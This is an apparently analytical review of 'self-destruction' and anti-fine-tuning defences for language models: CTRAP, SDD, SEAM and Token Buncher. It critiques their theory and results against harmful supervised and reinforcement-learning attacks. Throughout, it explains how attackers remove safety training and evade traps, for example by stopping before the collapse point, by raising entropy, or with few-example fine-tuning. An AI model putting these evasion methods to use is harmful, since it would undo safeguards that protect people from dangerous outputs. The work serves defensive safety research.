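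A toy model shows why the distance to the trap matters. Suppose the log-odds of writing "error" at each position are $20w - 10$, where $w$ is a single weight. The released model has $w = 0$, and the simulated step takes it to $w = 1$. The probability of "error" is then about 0.005% at release and 99.995% after the step, as the developer intended. But an attacker who stops at $w = 0.2$ gets a model that writes "error" with a probability of 0.25% per token, and 78% of its 100-token answers are free of the word. At $w = 0.3$, only 16% are. If the model complies with harmful requests at $w = 0.2$, the attacker can stop there and avoid the trap. An attack that changes a different weight instead of $w$ would never trigger it.

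### Which way the collapse loss should move

By the definition above, the collapse loss is high in a working model and should fall when the trap is triggered. But Yi and colleagues report that it rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning while the harmful loss falls, and they take this as a sign that the trap has worked. They also report that the collapse loss stays low during benign fine-tuning. Their appendix describes CTRAP as optimising for a high collapse loss at $\theta'$, although their objective minimises it.

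The plot most likely shows a different quantity from the one in the formula, under the same name. It could be the ordinary loss on the conversations' proper answers, which would rise as the model collapsed. If the plot showed the formula's quantity, harmful training would be making "error" less likely. The sample answers rule this out, at least for the prompts printed. Asked where to drive over the speed limit, the attacked model writes "It is" and then "error" over and over. The formula is probably right, since it agrees with the sample answers.

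The mistake would matter less if other measurements showed the collapse, but the experiments include no test of general capability, such as MMLU, after an attack. The only evidence that the model loses its abilities is the mislabelled or misdescribed curve and a few sample answers. The other results reported for attacked models are all harmfulness scores, which don't distinguish a collapse from a refusal.

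### How CTRAP performed

Yi and colleagues considered a fine-tuning service and tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The undefended versions went through the same safety training without the trap, which makes them a proper control. The attacks used LoRA at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and made 20 passes through 100 to 500 examples from BeaverTails. Most of the harmful data for the defence also came from BeaverTails, but the individual examples were different.

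The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test requests for which a moderation model, shown both the request and the answer, judged the result harmful:

| Harmful examples | Gemma-2-9B, undefended | Gemma-2-9B, CTRAP | Llama-2-7B, undefended | Llama-2-7B, CTRAP | Qwen2-7B, undefended | Qwen2-7B, CTRAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 13.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 22.6 | 2.5 | 25.0 | 3.4 | 17.0 | 1.4 |
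| 300 | 43.8 | 2.5 | 36.4 | 2.7 | 21.7 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 44.0 | 12.8 | 30.6 | 1.2 |
| 500 | 65.5 | 11.3 | 52.6 | 30.7 | 36.7 | 1.6 |

CTRAP made a large difference on all three models. With 500 examples, the best of four other defences (Vaccine, Booster, RepNoise and an unlearning method called NPO) scored 58.0 on Gemma, 44.2 on Llama and 30.9 on Qwen. With 100 examples, NPO did slightly better than CTRAP on Gemma and Llama, but its protection weakened quickly as the number of examples increased.

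The Llama results are hard to reconcile with the idea of a trap. The researchers describe a collapse that gets worse as harmful training continues. If so, harmfulness should stay low or fall in the longer runs, because a model that can only write "error" can't give harmful answers. On Llama, harmfulness rose from 2.7 to 30.7 between 300 and 500 examples. Nonsense being scored as compliance doesn't explain this, because the score based on the answer alone also rose, from 1.0 to 23.0. The 500-example run took about 1,000 training steps, compared with about 600 for 300 examples, so either the extra data or the extra steps could have caused the rise, but the collapse should have prevented it in both cases.

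When the harmful examples made up a quarter of otherwise ordinary film-review data, harmfulness fell from 28.4 to 3.3 on Gemma, from 30.2 to 5.0 on Llama and from 21.8 to 0.9 on Qwen. (The comparison with other methods is less reliable here. On Gemma the figures for Vaccine and NPO are identical in every column, and the paper's summary of all three models swaps the results of RepNoise and Booster for attacks with purely harmful data. Neither mistake affects the figures for CTRAP.)

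Ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well with the trap as without it. Adding the trap changed average accuracy across the three models from 93.0% to 93.7% on judging film reviews and from 85.6% to 84.9% on sorting news stories, and left it at 40.7% on grade-school maths. In the maths average, a fall on Qwen from 60.5% to 57.5% offset a rise on Gemma from 50.7% to 53.8%. As with SEAM, these scores cover only the task the user was training the model to do.

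Adding the trap makes safety training take 2.8 times as long and use an extra 6.72 gigabytes of GPU memory. The developer does this training only once, and later fine-tuning takes the same time and memory as for any other model.

### Sensitivity to the simulated step

Yi and colleagues varied the step size $\alpha$ and the weight of the trap $\lambda$ separately, and attacked each version with 100 harmful examples. The scores at the default settings match those of Llama-2-7B, so the undefended score to compare them with is 13.0:

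| Setting | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmfulness when varying $\alpha$ | 12.2 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| Harmfulness when varying $\lambda$ | 6.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 12.2 |

Halving the step size nearly quadrupled harmfulness. Dividing it by ten removed almost all the protection, and multiplying it by five removed about as much. Accuracy on film reviews stayed between 91.3% and 92.9% throughout, so a developer who tested only ordinary fine-tuning would not notice that the trap had failed.

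The researchers suggest that a step of the wrong size simulates a real attack poorly. The toy model is consistent with this. With a very small $\alpha$, the hypothetical weights are almost the same as the real ones, so training requires nearly the same model both to answer properly and to write "error". With a very large $\alpha$, the model collapses only after the attacker has got what they want. At high $\lambda$, the trap may also interfere with the safety training itself.

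This sensitivity is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for the fine-tuning services the researchers had in mind. A service provider can match $\alpha$ to its own learning rate, but the publisher of an open-weight model has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing the attacker's learning rate. None of the CTRAP experiments varied the attack's learning rate or used full fine-tuning. The default settings are best in both rows, as one would expect if the researchers had tuned them on attacks like these.

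### Pairing harmful requests with irrelevant answers

SDD is much simpler. The researchers took harmful requests from BeaverTails and paired each with a random answer from Alpaca or LIMA, two collections of good answers to ordinary instructions. A request for help with cyberbullying a child, for example, got a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A random answer might occasionally be relevant, such as an explanation of how to synthesise nitroglycerin after a question about bombs. So they used a separate model to turn each request and answer into vectors, and drew a new answer whenever the cosine similarity between the two vectors exceeded a threshold.

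This gave about 8,000 pairs, on which they ran standard supervised fine-tuning for 500 steps at a very low learning rate ($5 \times 10^{-7}$). If $x_i$ is a harmful request and $\tilde y_i$ its irrelevant answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SDD}}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p(\tilde y_i \mid x_i;\, \theta)$$

SDD's formula doesn't simulate an attack or measure what one would do to the model. SDD also doesn't need compliant answers to harmful requests, whereas CTRAP and SEAM both need thousands. A developer can add SDD after pretraining, after instruction tuning, or after training on human preferences.

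### The argument for SDD

The case that *SDD* makes for the method comes down to four claims:

1. Harmful fine-tuning trains the model to prefer the attacker's answer to the answer it gave before.
2. The earlier answers therefore become less likely.
3. Those answers were high-quality ordinary text, so making them less likely damages the model's general capability.
4. A model without general capability can't give useful answers to harmful requests, including requests that were not in the attacker's data.

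The paper derives the second claim from the first with a formula for pairwise preferences. Let $y_c$ be the attacker's answer, $y_o$ the original one, $\pi_\theta$ the model's probabilities and $\pi_*$ the probabilities of the ideal model from the attacker's point of view. Harmful fine-tuning supposedly maximises

$$\frac{\pi_*(y_c \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_*(y_c \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) + \pi_*(y_o \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_o \mid x)}$$

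and the researchers conclude that $\pi_*(y_o \mid x)$ must decrease. But $\pi_*$ is a fixed target, and training can change only $\pi_\theta$, which appears in the denominators. Suppose the attacker's ideal model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.8 and the original answer 0.1, while the current model has these the other way round. The expression equals 0.98. Once the model has learned exactly what the attacker wanted, it equals 0.5. Successful training lowers the quantity that the attacker is meant to be maximising.

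The second claim holds because the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. If the harmful answer gets 90% of the probability, the Rowling biography can have at most 10%, however likely it was before.

### Whether losing an answer means losing a skill

SDD depends on the third claim, which doesn't follow from the second. The model becomes less likely to answer a *harmful request* with a biography, but its general capability depends on how likely it is to write a biography when asked for one.

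A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

An attacker can make the biography a thousand times less likely after a question about bullying by making only its first word a thousand times less likely. The probabilities of the later words, given the words before them, can stay the same. These probabilities reflect the model's knowledge of Rowling and of English, and the attacker's data don't directly train the model to change them, because the data contain harmful answers and no biographies.

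Fine-tuning an undefended chat model on harmful data also makes its original answers less likely. Those answers are refusals in grammatical, polite English, and the model loses them without losing its grammar. If unlearning fluent answers were enough to destroy fluency, every harmful fine-tuning attack would destroy the model and nobody would need SDD. Unlearning the irrelevant answers might affect far more of the model, because they cover many subjects and styles, while refusals are short and all alike. That is plausible, but it is a hypothesis about how the model stores the answers, and the argument doesn't support it.

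A formula from another defence shows what would have to be true. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, work out how one training step on some examples changes the loss on a different example. Leaving out averages over tokens and higher-order terms, the change is

$$\Delta L(o) \approx -\eta \sum_i A(o)\; K(o, i)\; G(i)$$

where $G(i)$ is the error signal from training example $i$, $A(o)$ is how strongly the loss on the other example $o$ depends on the model's output there, and $K(o, i)$ measures the representational overlap between the two examples. They apply it to harmless training examples, but the same algebra works for harmful ones. Without overlap, harmful training leaves ordinary requests alone, whatever the model used to say in reply to harmful ones. For SDD to work as intended, $K$ between harmful and ordinary requests has to be large, and the combined effect has to raise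 the loss on ordinary requests.

SDD training could make $K$ larger or smaller. Because the answers are random, a harmful request does not help the model predict which answer will follow, so it can do no better than write a typical good answer on any subject. It might learn to do this by processing harmful requests as though they were ordinary ones. The two would then share more of the network, and harmful training would also affect how the model handles ordinary requests. Alternatively, the model might learn to recognise a harmful request and switch to another subject. An attacker could then reverse the switch and leave the rest of the model intact, much as fine-tuning removes refusals. Both kinds of model could reach the same value of $L_{\text{SDD}}$, so the training does not favour the one that self-destructs.

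The fourth claim depends on the third. The researchers accept that the attacked model will learn the harmful answers in the attacker's data, but expect it to produce nonsense for other harmful requests. Harmful training generalises very well in undefended models, as the ten-example attacks by Qi and colleagues showed. Only a real loss of general capability would prevent that generalisation.

### What the theorem adds

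The paper also offers a theorem that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general capability. The theorem treats the model as a linear classifier that picks from a list of features. Some features predict the right answer reliably, and others do so only in some circumstances. The original model uses $\bar n_v$ reliable and $\bar n_s$ unreliable features, and a near-ideal harmful model uses $n_v^*$ and $n_s^*$. The theorem assumes that the fine-tuned model is a weighted average of the two. Under these assumptions, fine-tuning lowers accuracy on general tasks in some cases where the harmful model has fewer reliable features and more unreliable ones than the original.

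If the two models have no features in common, a sufficient condition is

$$\frac{(1-p)(\bar n_s + n_s^*) + \bar n_v + n_v^*}{\sqrt{\bar n_s + n_s^*}} \;<\; \frac{(1-p)\,\bar n_s + \bar n_v}{\sqrt{\bar n_s}}$$

where $p$ describes how often the unreliable features fail. This can happen. With $p = 0.5$, ten reliable features and one unreliable feature in the original model, and five and eight in the harmful one, the left side is 6.5 and the right side 10.5. The printed proof tries to reach the result by another route and fails. It requires the top of the left-hand fraction, with $n_v^*$ replaced by the larger $\bar n_v$, to be smaller than the top of the right-hand one, and this would make a sum of non-negative counts less than zero. The theorem is still true within its assumptions, because the larger denominator on the left can do the work.

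The theorem gives SDD little support, however. Irrelevant answers appear nowhere in it or its proof, so it applies equally to a model that refuses. It amounts to the observation that training on data that are poor for general tasks can make a model worse at those tasks. This is one way to describe the general ability that a model naturally loses from an attack.

### How SDD performed

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. The researchers attacked Llama-2-7B-Chat with up to 100 harmful examples and used the test from Qi and colleagues, where the harmfulness rate counts only answers with the top score of 5:

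| Harmful examples | Undefended: mean score | Undefended: rate | SDD: mean score | SDD: rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.06 | 0.3% | 2.14 | 0% |
| 10 | 3.58 | 50.0% | 2.14 | 0% |
| 50 | 4.52 | 80.3% | 2.57 | 0% |
| 100 | 4.54 | 80.0% | 1.57 | 0% |

A rate of 0% doesn't mean the answers were harmless, as the paper acknowledges. A model whose answers all scored 4 would have the same rate. The mean of 2.57 after 50 examples implies that at least some answers scored 3 or more. The defended model also starts with a higher mean than the undefended one, perhaps because the judge scores a change of subject as more harmful than a refusal. Even so, the gap between 4.54 and 1.57 after 100 examples is large. The protection was weaker on the base model Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training. Its harmfulness rate after an attack was 15% to 21% with SDD and 43% to 57% without it.

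The evidence for self-destruction comes from two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science. Both offer four options, so guessing gets about 25%:

| | Chat model: MMLU | Chat model: OpenBookQA | Base model: MMLU | Base model: OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended, no attack | 46.4% | 33.4% | 38.9% | 31.4% |
| SDD, no attack | 47.0% | 33.0% | 45.8% | 31.8% |
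| SDD, after benign fine-tuning | 49.1% | 35.0% | 45.9% | 32.6% |
| SDD, after harmful fine-tuning | 29.3% | 13.8% | 25.8% | 13.4% |

The chat model lost almost 18 points on MMLU after harmful fine-tuning, and gained two after fine-tuning on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The scores on OpenBookQA are well below chance, more likely because the model consistently picks wrong options or can't handle the format than because it has only forgotten some science. The defence also raised the base model's MMLU score by seven points before any attack. A base model apparently learns something about answering questions from good answers, even when they are paired with the wrong questions.

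The table has no row for an undefended model after the same harmful fine-tuning, so it is impossible to tell how much of the loss is due to SDD and how much would have happened without it. Harmful fine-tuning can cause a very large loss in an undefended model, as Hossain and colleagues found with Qwen3-8B, or a very small one, as with Llama-2-7B-Chat in the SEAM experiments. Going by the Llama result, SDD probably caused much of the 18-point loss, but that result comes from other attacks with other data, and one additional run would have settled the question. The comparison with benign fine-tuning lacks the same control. It shows that harmful data did more damage than ordinary data, which could also happen to a model without SDD.

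The results don't report harmfulness and capability together for each attack either, so we can't tell whether an attacker who used ten examples ended up with a model that still refused to cooperate but kept most of its skills, or with a ruined one.

Some of the sample answers suggest that SDD often works by anchoring. After harmful fine-tuning, the model still gave irrelevant answers to simple harmful requests. The researchers present this as a success, and it is one for safety, but it means that the attack had not trained the irrelevant answers away. The loss of general capability that should follow from losing those answers had therefore not begun in these cases. For requests that needed more skill, such as how to hack into a computer, the model couldn't complete the task.

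*SDD* reports that the defence still worked when the attacker used twenty times as much data, and that it also protected two other small models, Phi-2 and GLM-3. The largest model the researchers had the resources to fine-tune had 7 billion parameters. To address the obvious complaint that a model should tell people when it is refusing, they also tried putting a fixed refusal sentence before every irrelevant answer. The resulting model refused explicitly more often and resisted attacks about as well, but they tested only its harmlessness after an attack, not its general capability.

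### A rehearsed endpoint and a link through data

CTRAP training checks at every step whether the model would collapse at $\theta'$ and corrects it if not, so the developer has direct evidence of a collapse. That evidence covers only one point, one simulated step away in one direction. Real attacks take hundreds of steps, and the Llama results show a model becoming more harmful in the longer runs. SDD training, by contrast, never checks for a collapse. If harmful training does ruin the model, that is a side effect of how the network learned its irrelevant answers, and the effect could differ between models.

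*A Few Steps Further* groups SDD with SEAM because both try to tie harmful learning to a loss of capability without simulating an attack. It also finds that the protection from CTRAP and SDD weakens under longer training. SEAM's cosine term measures the tie, but SDD has no such measure. A developer could add one by estimating $K$ for pairs of harmful and ordinary requests, or by computing the same cosine, before and after SDD training. If neither changed much, there would be little reason to expect ordinary skills to degrade in an attack.

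CTRAP has the advantage of letting the developer choose what happens at the simulated endpoint. Replacing "error" with a refusal would turn it into an anchoring defence, much like the safety-training stage of Antibody as *A Few Steps Further* describes it. A refusal at $\theta'$ only requires the model to keep doing what it did at $\theta$, while a collapse requires it to go from competent answers to a single repeated word within one small step. That may be why the result depends so heavily on step size.

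## Harmful reinforcement learning

SEAM, CTRAP and SDD were all designed for attacks that use supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker supplies answers for the model to imitate. An attacker can instead use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers and needs only a way to score them. Several studies have found that reinforcement learning damages a model's old skills less than supervised fine-tuning does, which would leave a self-destruction defence with less damage to amplify.

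### Training on the model's own answers

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning raises this probability for answers that come from somewhere else. Reinforcement learning samples the answers from the model itself and minimises

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x, y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

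where the advantage $A$ is positive for answers that scored better than the model's other answers to the same prompt and negative for those that scored worse. Researchers call this on-policy training, because the answers come from the current model (the "policy").

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from its own. If one answer out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that if all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

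### Why it might forget less

*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised training on maths, chemistry questions and tool use, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and many different settings. It measures forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks and compares the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new skill and keeping old ones. With reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores hardly changed as the new skill improved, but they fell with supervised training, most sharply when the new skill was maths.

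The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$D$ is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if the trained model almost never gives answers that the original often gave. In a small image classifier, a curve based on $D$ explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%, even when weighted by Fisher importance. In the language models, $D$ explained 71%.

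On-policy training tends to keep $D$ small because it can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and both B and C are right. Removing A and keeping the ratio of B to C gives 75% B and 25% C. Supervised training on examples that always answer C ends at 100% C. Both resulting models are always right, but the first has a divergence of 0.92 from the original and the second has 2.30. (These figures measure the divergence from new to old, as the paper's theorem does, which is the opposite direction to $D$. This measure predicted forgetting in the classifier almost as well as $D$ did.) According to the theorem, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect solution closest to the original model, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

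Supervised training can also find a solution close to the original model if someone chooses the examples for that purpose. In the classifier, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's behaviour caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

### Confirmations and disputes

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same gap in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B learned an arithmetic puzzle from another model's answers, it gained 25.5 points on the puzzle and lost an average of 36.4 on other tasks. When trained with GRPO, it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing on the other tasks. Those tasks included two safety tests, so some of the loss in the first case came from the model refusing less often. Removing the usual penalty for departing from the original model made little difference in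 most cases, so they attribute the smaller losses to on-policy data, which the model generates itself during training. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this explanation. In its hardest test, replaying a model's own outputs cut the average loss on earlier tasks from 13.9 points to 0.7.

The evidence for KL divergence as the explanation is weaker. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more old skill than supervised training in a 3-billion-parameter model, despite a larger divergence. However, the reinforcement learning run started from the supervised model, so it wasn't a clean comparison of the two methods.

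A more serious objection is that the supervised runs may have used poor settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated one comparison from *Retaining by Doing* with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. Supervised training then matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no forgetting. They also compared it with an on-policy method called self-distillation on three tasks, choosing settings for both learning and retention. Supervised training lost less on chemistry (1.4 points against 3.2), about the same on tool use, and more on bar-exam questions (9.9 against 5.4). Self-distillation worked across a wider range of settings. Reinforcement learning may likewise make forgetting easier to avoid, but supervised training can also avoid it with suitable settings.

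Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting. Shen and colleagues found that models can lose solutions they learned earlier in the same training run. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, models began to forget old behaviour when the new target was far from anything they already did. This might happen when an attacker trains a model that never complies with harmful requests, but the models people have attacked with reinforcement learning complied often enough to learn from those responses.

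### What harmful reinforcement learning costs the attacker

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Buncher*, compared harmful supervised and reinforcement training directly, with similar amounts of computing. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without any defence. Harmful answers are the share that a moderation model flagged on a set of 313 dangerous requests:

| Attack | Harmful answers | Grade-school maths | Harder maths | MMLU-Pro |
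| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 70.4% | 57.2% |
| Supervised, lowest learning rate | 30.0% | 87.6% | 70.8% | 57.1% |
| Supervised, middle learning rate | 65.5% | 33.2% | 61.0% | 49.6% |
| Supervised, highest learning rate | 68.1% | 49.4% | 52.6% | 45.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 57.1% |

Reinforcement learning made the model the most harmful and, without an added defence, barely reduced its capabilities. The result was similar with LoRA.

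The supervised attacks look more destructive here than they need to be. Grade-school maths fell by 56 points at the middle learning rate but recovered somewhat at the highest, which is odd if training was steadily erasing the skill. The model may have learned to answer without working through the steps. The source of the answers could matter too. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Gemma model forgot much more than a Qwen model when both learned from a larger Qwen model's answers. In Feng and colleagues' own results on Ministral-8B, the gentlest supervised attack reached 69% harmful answers while lowering MMLU-Pro by less than a tenth and slightly raising grade-school maths. This is an exception to the strict trade-off they describe for supervised attackers.

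Small updates are a particular problem for SEAM. In its own tests, the defended model collapsed once the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps reached about 0.02. For the reinforcement learning attacks in *Token Buncher*, the same product is about 0.0001. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but such attacks probably change the weights too little to trigger the collapse.

Feng and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, among other models. The last two columns show accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that were reworded to state a malicious purpose. Models that refuse these questions score below the 25% expected from guessing.

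| Defence | Grade-school maths before attack | Harmful answers after attack | Hazardous questions before | Hazardous questions after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.4% | 78.6% | 15.0% | 65.4% |
| CTRAP | 60.2% | 68.7% | 7.5% | 53.4% |
| SEAM | 36.4% | 71.9% | 14.4% | 53.3% |
| Token Buncher | 87.6% | 0.3% | 8.1% | 8.0% |

SEAM and CTRAP gave little protection, and neither defended model collapsed enough to stop answering the hazardous questions. Both defences also damaged the model far more before the attack than their developers had reported for other models. Feng and colleagues used the default settings from the original papers, which may suit Qwen2.5 poorly, so both methods could probably do better with different settings.

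### Removing the variety that reinforcement learning needs

Token Buncher makes the model's answers to harmful requests so predictable that there is nothing for a reward to choose between. It measures predictability by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely, and 0.008 if one has a probability of 99.9% and the other 0.1%.

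Feng and colleagues prove that the expected gradient of the attacker's objective $J$ obeys

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta J \rVert \le C\,\sqrt{\bar H}$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy and $C$ depends on the size of the rewards and on the network. The proof treats an answer as one choice among many. Each sampled answer pushes its own probability up or down, and these pushes average out to almost nothing if nearly every sample is the same.

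Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of the time and complies 0.1% of the time, and the attacker rewards only compliance. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the compliant answer's logit is $0.001 \times 0.999$, or about 0.001. If the model were equally likely to refuse or comply, the gradient would be 0.25. Optimisers such as Adam enlarge small gradients, so a small gradient doesn't by itself stop the training. But if the attacker samples four answers per request, only 0.4% of requests will produce a compliant answer. For the other requests, all four answers will be practically identical refusals with the same reward.

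Training the model to minimise entropy on a fixed set of harmful requests didn't generalise well. After an attack, 42.5% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were still harmful. Feng and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning for the defence as well. The model samples its own answers to harmful requests and earns more reward the lower their entropy. It also earns more reward for staying close to the original model on ordinary requests.

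The second component, the Token Noiser, is designed for attacks that get through. A model that nearly always refuses may still rank a compliant word second, so if training weakens the refusal, that word becomes the most likely. The Token Noiser randomizes this ranking by training the model, on harmful requests, towards a target that gives the refusal's next token 99% of the probability and spreads the other 1% randomly over the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, each gets about one in ten million. Normal refusals aren't affected, but an attack that moves probability away from them should mostly amplify noise and produce gibberish.

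### Results and the cost to ordinary users

Across three models and four reinforcement learning algorithms, the defended models gave harmful answers to less than 2% of requests after every standard attack, compared with 43% to 86% for the undefended models. The defence also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model. It was weaker on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, where about 12% of answers were harmful both before and after the attack, but without the defence, 70% were harmful after the attack. Harmful requests very unlike those in the defence's training data raised the rate on Qwen2.5-7B to about 14%. Adding some of these requests to the defence data lowered it to 0.5% or less, so protection depends on how well the developer anticipates the attacker's data.

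The defence did little harm to Qwen2.5-7B's performance at release. The model lost 1.8 points on grade-school maths and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro, and gained 2.4 on harder maths. It answered 96.0% of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 98.4%.

To see whether legitimate users could still train a defended model, Feng and colleagues taught the 3-billion-parameter version an arithmetic puzzle by supervised training and grade-school maths by reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose about as fast as the undefended model's on both tasks. A harmful reinforcement learning attack after this training still failed, with at most 0.64% of answers being harmful. But these tasks look nothing like harmful requests. Someone who uses reinforcement learning for legitimate security work, for instance, might find that the model gives the same refusal every time and can't learn from rewards either. Feng and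 colleagues didn't test such a case or measure whether benign training damages the model's other skills.

### A blocked signal with added damage

Feng and colleagues also tested the defence without the Token Noiser, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. These are results for Qwen2.5-7B after harmful reinforcement learning. In the last two rows, the attacker also tried to push the entropy back up:

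| Defence | Harmful answers | Grade-school maths | Harder maths | MMLU-Pro | Hazardous questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.6% | 89.2% | 72.4% | 57.1% | 65.3% |
| Low entropy only | 2.2% | 89.0% | 73.6% | 57.2% | 46.7% |
| Low entropy and noise | 0.3% | 68.8% | 54.2% | 45.1% | 8.0% |
| Low entropy only, attacker raises entropy | 71.9% | 87.8% | 74.2% | 56.7% | 39.2% |
| Low entropy and noise, attacker raises entropy | 1.6% | 58.4% | 42.8% | 44.8% | 6.6% |

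Low entropy on its own partly blocks the learning signal. The model kept its skills and mostly kept refusing, as it would under an anchoring defence, but it became much more willing to answer hazardous multiple-choice questions.

The noise adds engineered damage. With it, the standard attack lowered the three ordinary scores by 20% to 26% of their pre-attack values, while the undefended model lost almost nothing. That exceeds the 10% loss that Hossain and colleagues allow an attacker. But the damaged model also stayed harmless, so this isn't self-destruction in the strict sense, where the model complies but has become incapable. Feng and colleagues don't explain why noise meant to disrupt answers to harmful requests also damaged maths. The most likely explanation is shared weights, in which case this part of the defence does rely on something like catastrophic forgetting.

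An attacker using supervised training can get around the block because the compliant answers come from a dataset, so the model never has to produce one by chance. In the example with 99.9% refusals, the magnitude of the supervised gradient with respect to the compliant answer's logit is 0.999, about a thousand times that of the reinforcement gradient. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the defence targets reinforcement learning, and tried adding SEAM's opposing-gradient term to cover supervised training. With this term, even a little harmful supervised training badly damaged the model's maths, but they warn that an attacker willing to accept a less capable model can still obtain harmful answers.

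## Whether legitimate fine-tuning can be spared

A self-destruction defence reacts to changes in the weights, which depend only on the training data, the settings and the starting model, whatever the purpose of the training. It can therefore spare legitimate fine-tuning only if harmful and legitimate data change the weights differently enough that only the harmful changes damage general capability. If a hospital and a would-be poisoner fine-tune the same model on the same questions and answers with the same settings, they get the same result, so the defence damages both models or neither. In practice their datasets would only partly overlap, so a developer needs to know how much overlap the defence can tolerate.

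### Hard cases

A hospital might fine-tune a model on toxicology, using questions about which doses of a drug are fatal and how fast a poison acts. A poisoner would want the same answers. A safety-trained model may refuse some of these questions at first, so the hospital's data, like harmful data, would train it to answer where it used to refuse. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn this shift from harmless examples and carry it over to harmful requests. The hospital's data would also cover antidotes and treatment, which may move the weights in a different direction, but none of the self-destruction papers measured whether that is enough to spare the model.

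A security firm that trains a model on malware analysis is in a somewhat better position. Its training examples have malicious code in the prompt and an explanation in the answer, while an attacker's have a request in the prompt and malicious code in the answer. Fine-tuning usually counts only errors in the answer, so the firm's data would train the model to explain malware rather than write it. But a firm that tests its clients' defences may also want the model to write working attacks, and then its data could be nearly identical to the attacker's.

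A legitimate dataset can also contain a few harmful examples. *Safety Offset Learning* reports that even datasets researchers treat as benign can include examples that moderation software flags. Suppose a company trains on 10,000 customer conversations, ten of which include harmful advice. Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on just ten harmful examples. A trap would therefore have to go off when a model is trained on ten such examples alone, but not when they are mixed with 9,990 ordinary ones.

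SEAM's opposing gradients could in principle do this. Let $q$ be the share of harmful examples, and suppose the rest resemble the ordinary text that the developer used to build the trap. With $g_h$ and $g_b$ as the harmful and benign gradients and $c$ as the cosine between them, one training step on the mixture changes the benign loss by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\left[(1-q)\,\lVert g_b\rVert^2 + q\,c\,\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\right]$$

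If $c$ is negative, the benign loss rises only when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{\lVert g_b\rVert}{|c|\,\lVert g_h\rVert}$$

With the invented numbers from the earlier example (a harmful gradient of length 2, a benign one of length 0.5 and a cosine of −0.8), the damage starts when 24% of the data are harmful. If the benign gradient has length 0.05, which is plausible for text the model already handles well, the damage starts at 3%. If the gradient for the company's own task is perpendicular to $g_b$, the ordinary examples don't counteract the damage at all, so even a tiny share of harmful data causes some.

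Experiments with SEAM's opposing gradients also gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues, who developed SEAM, saw no collapse when a fifth of the data was harmful. But when Feng and colleagues added the opposing-gradient term to Token Buncher, even a small amount of harmful supervised training badly damaged the model's ability to do maths.

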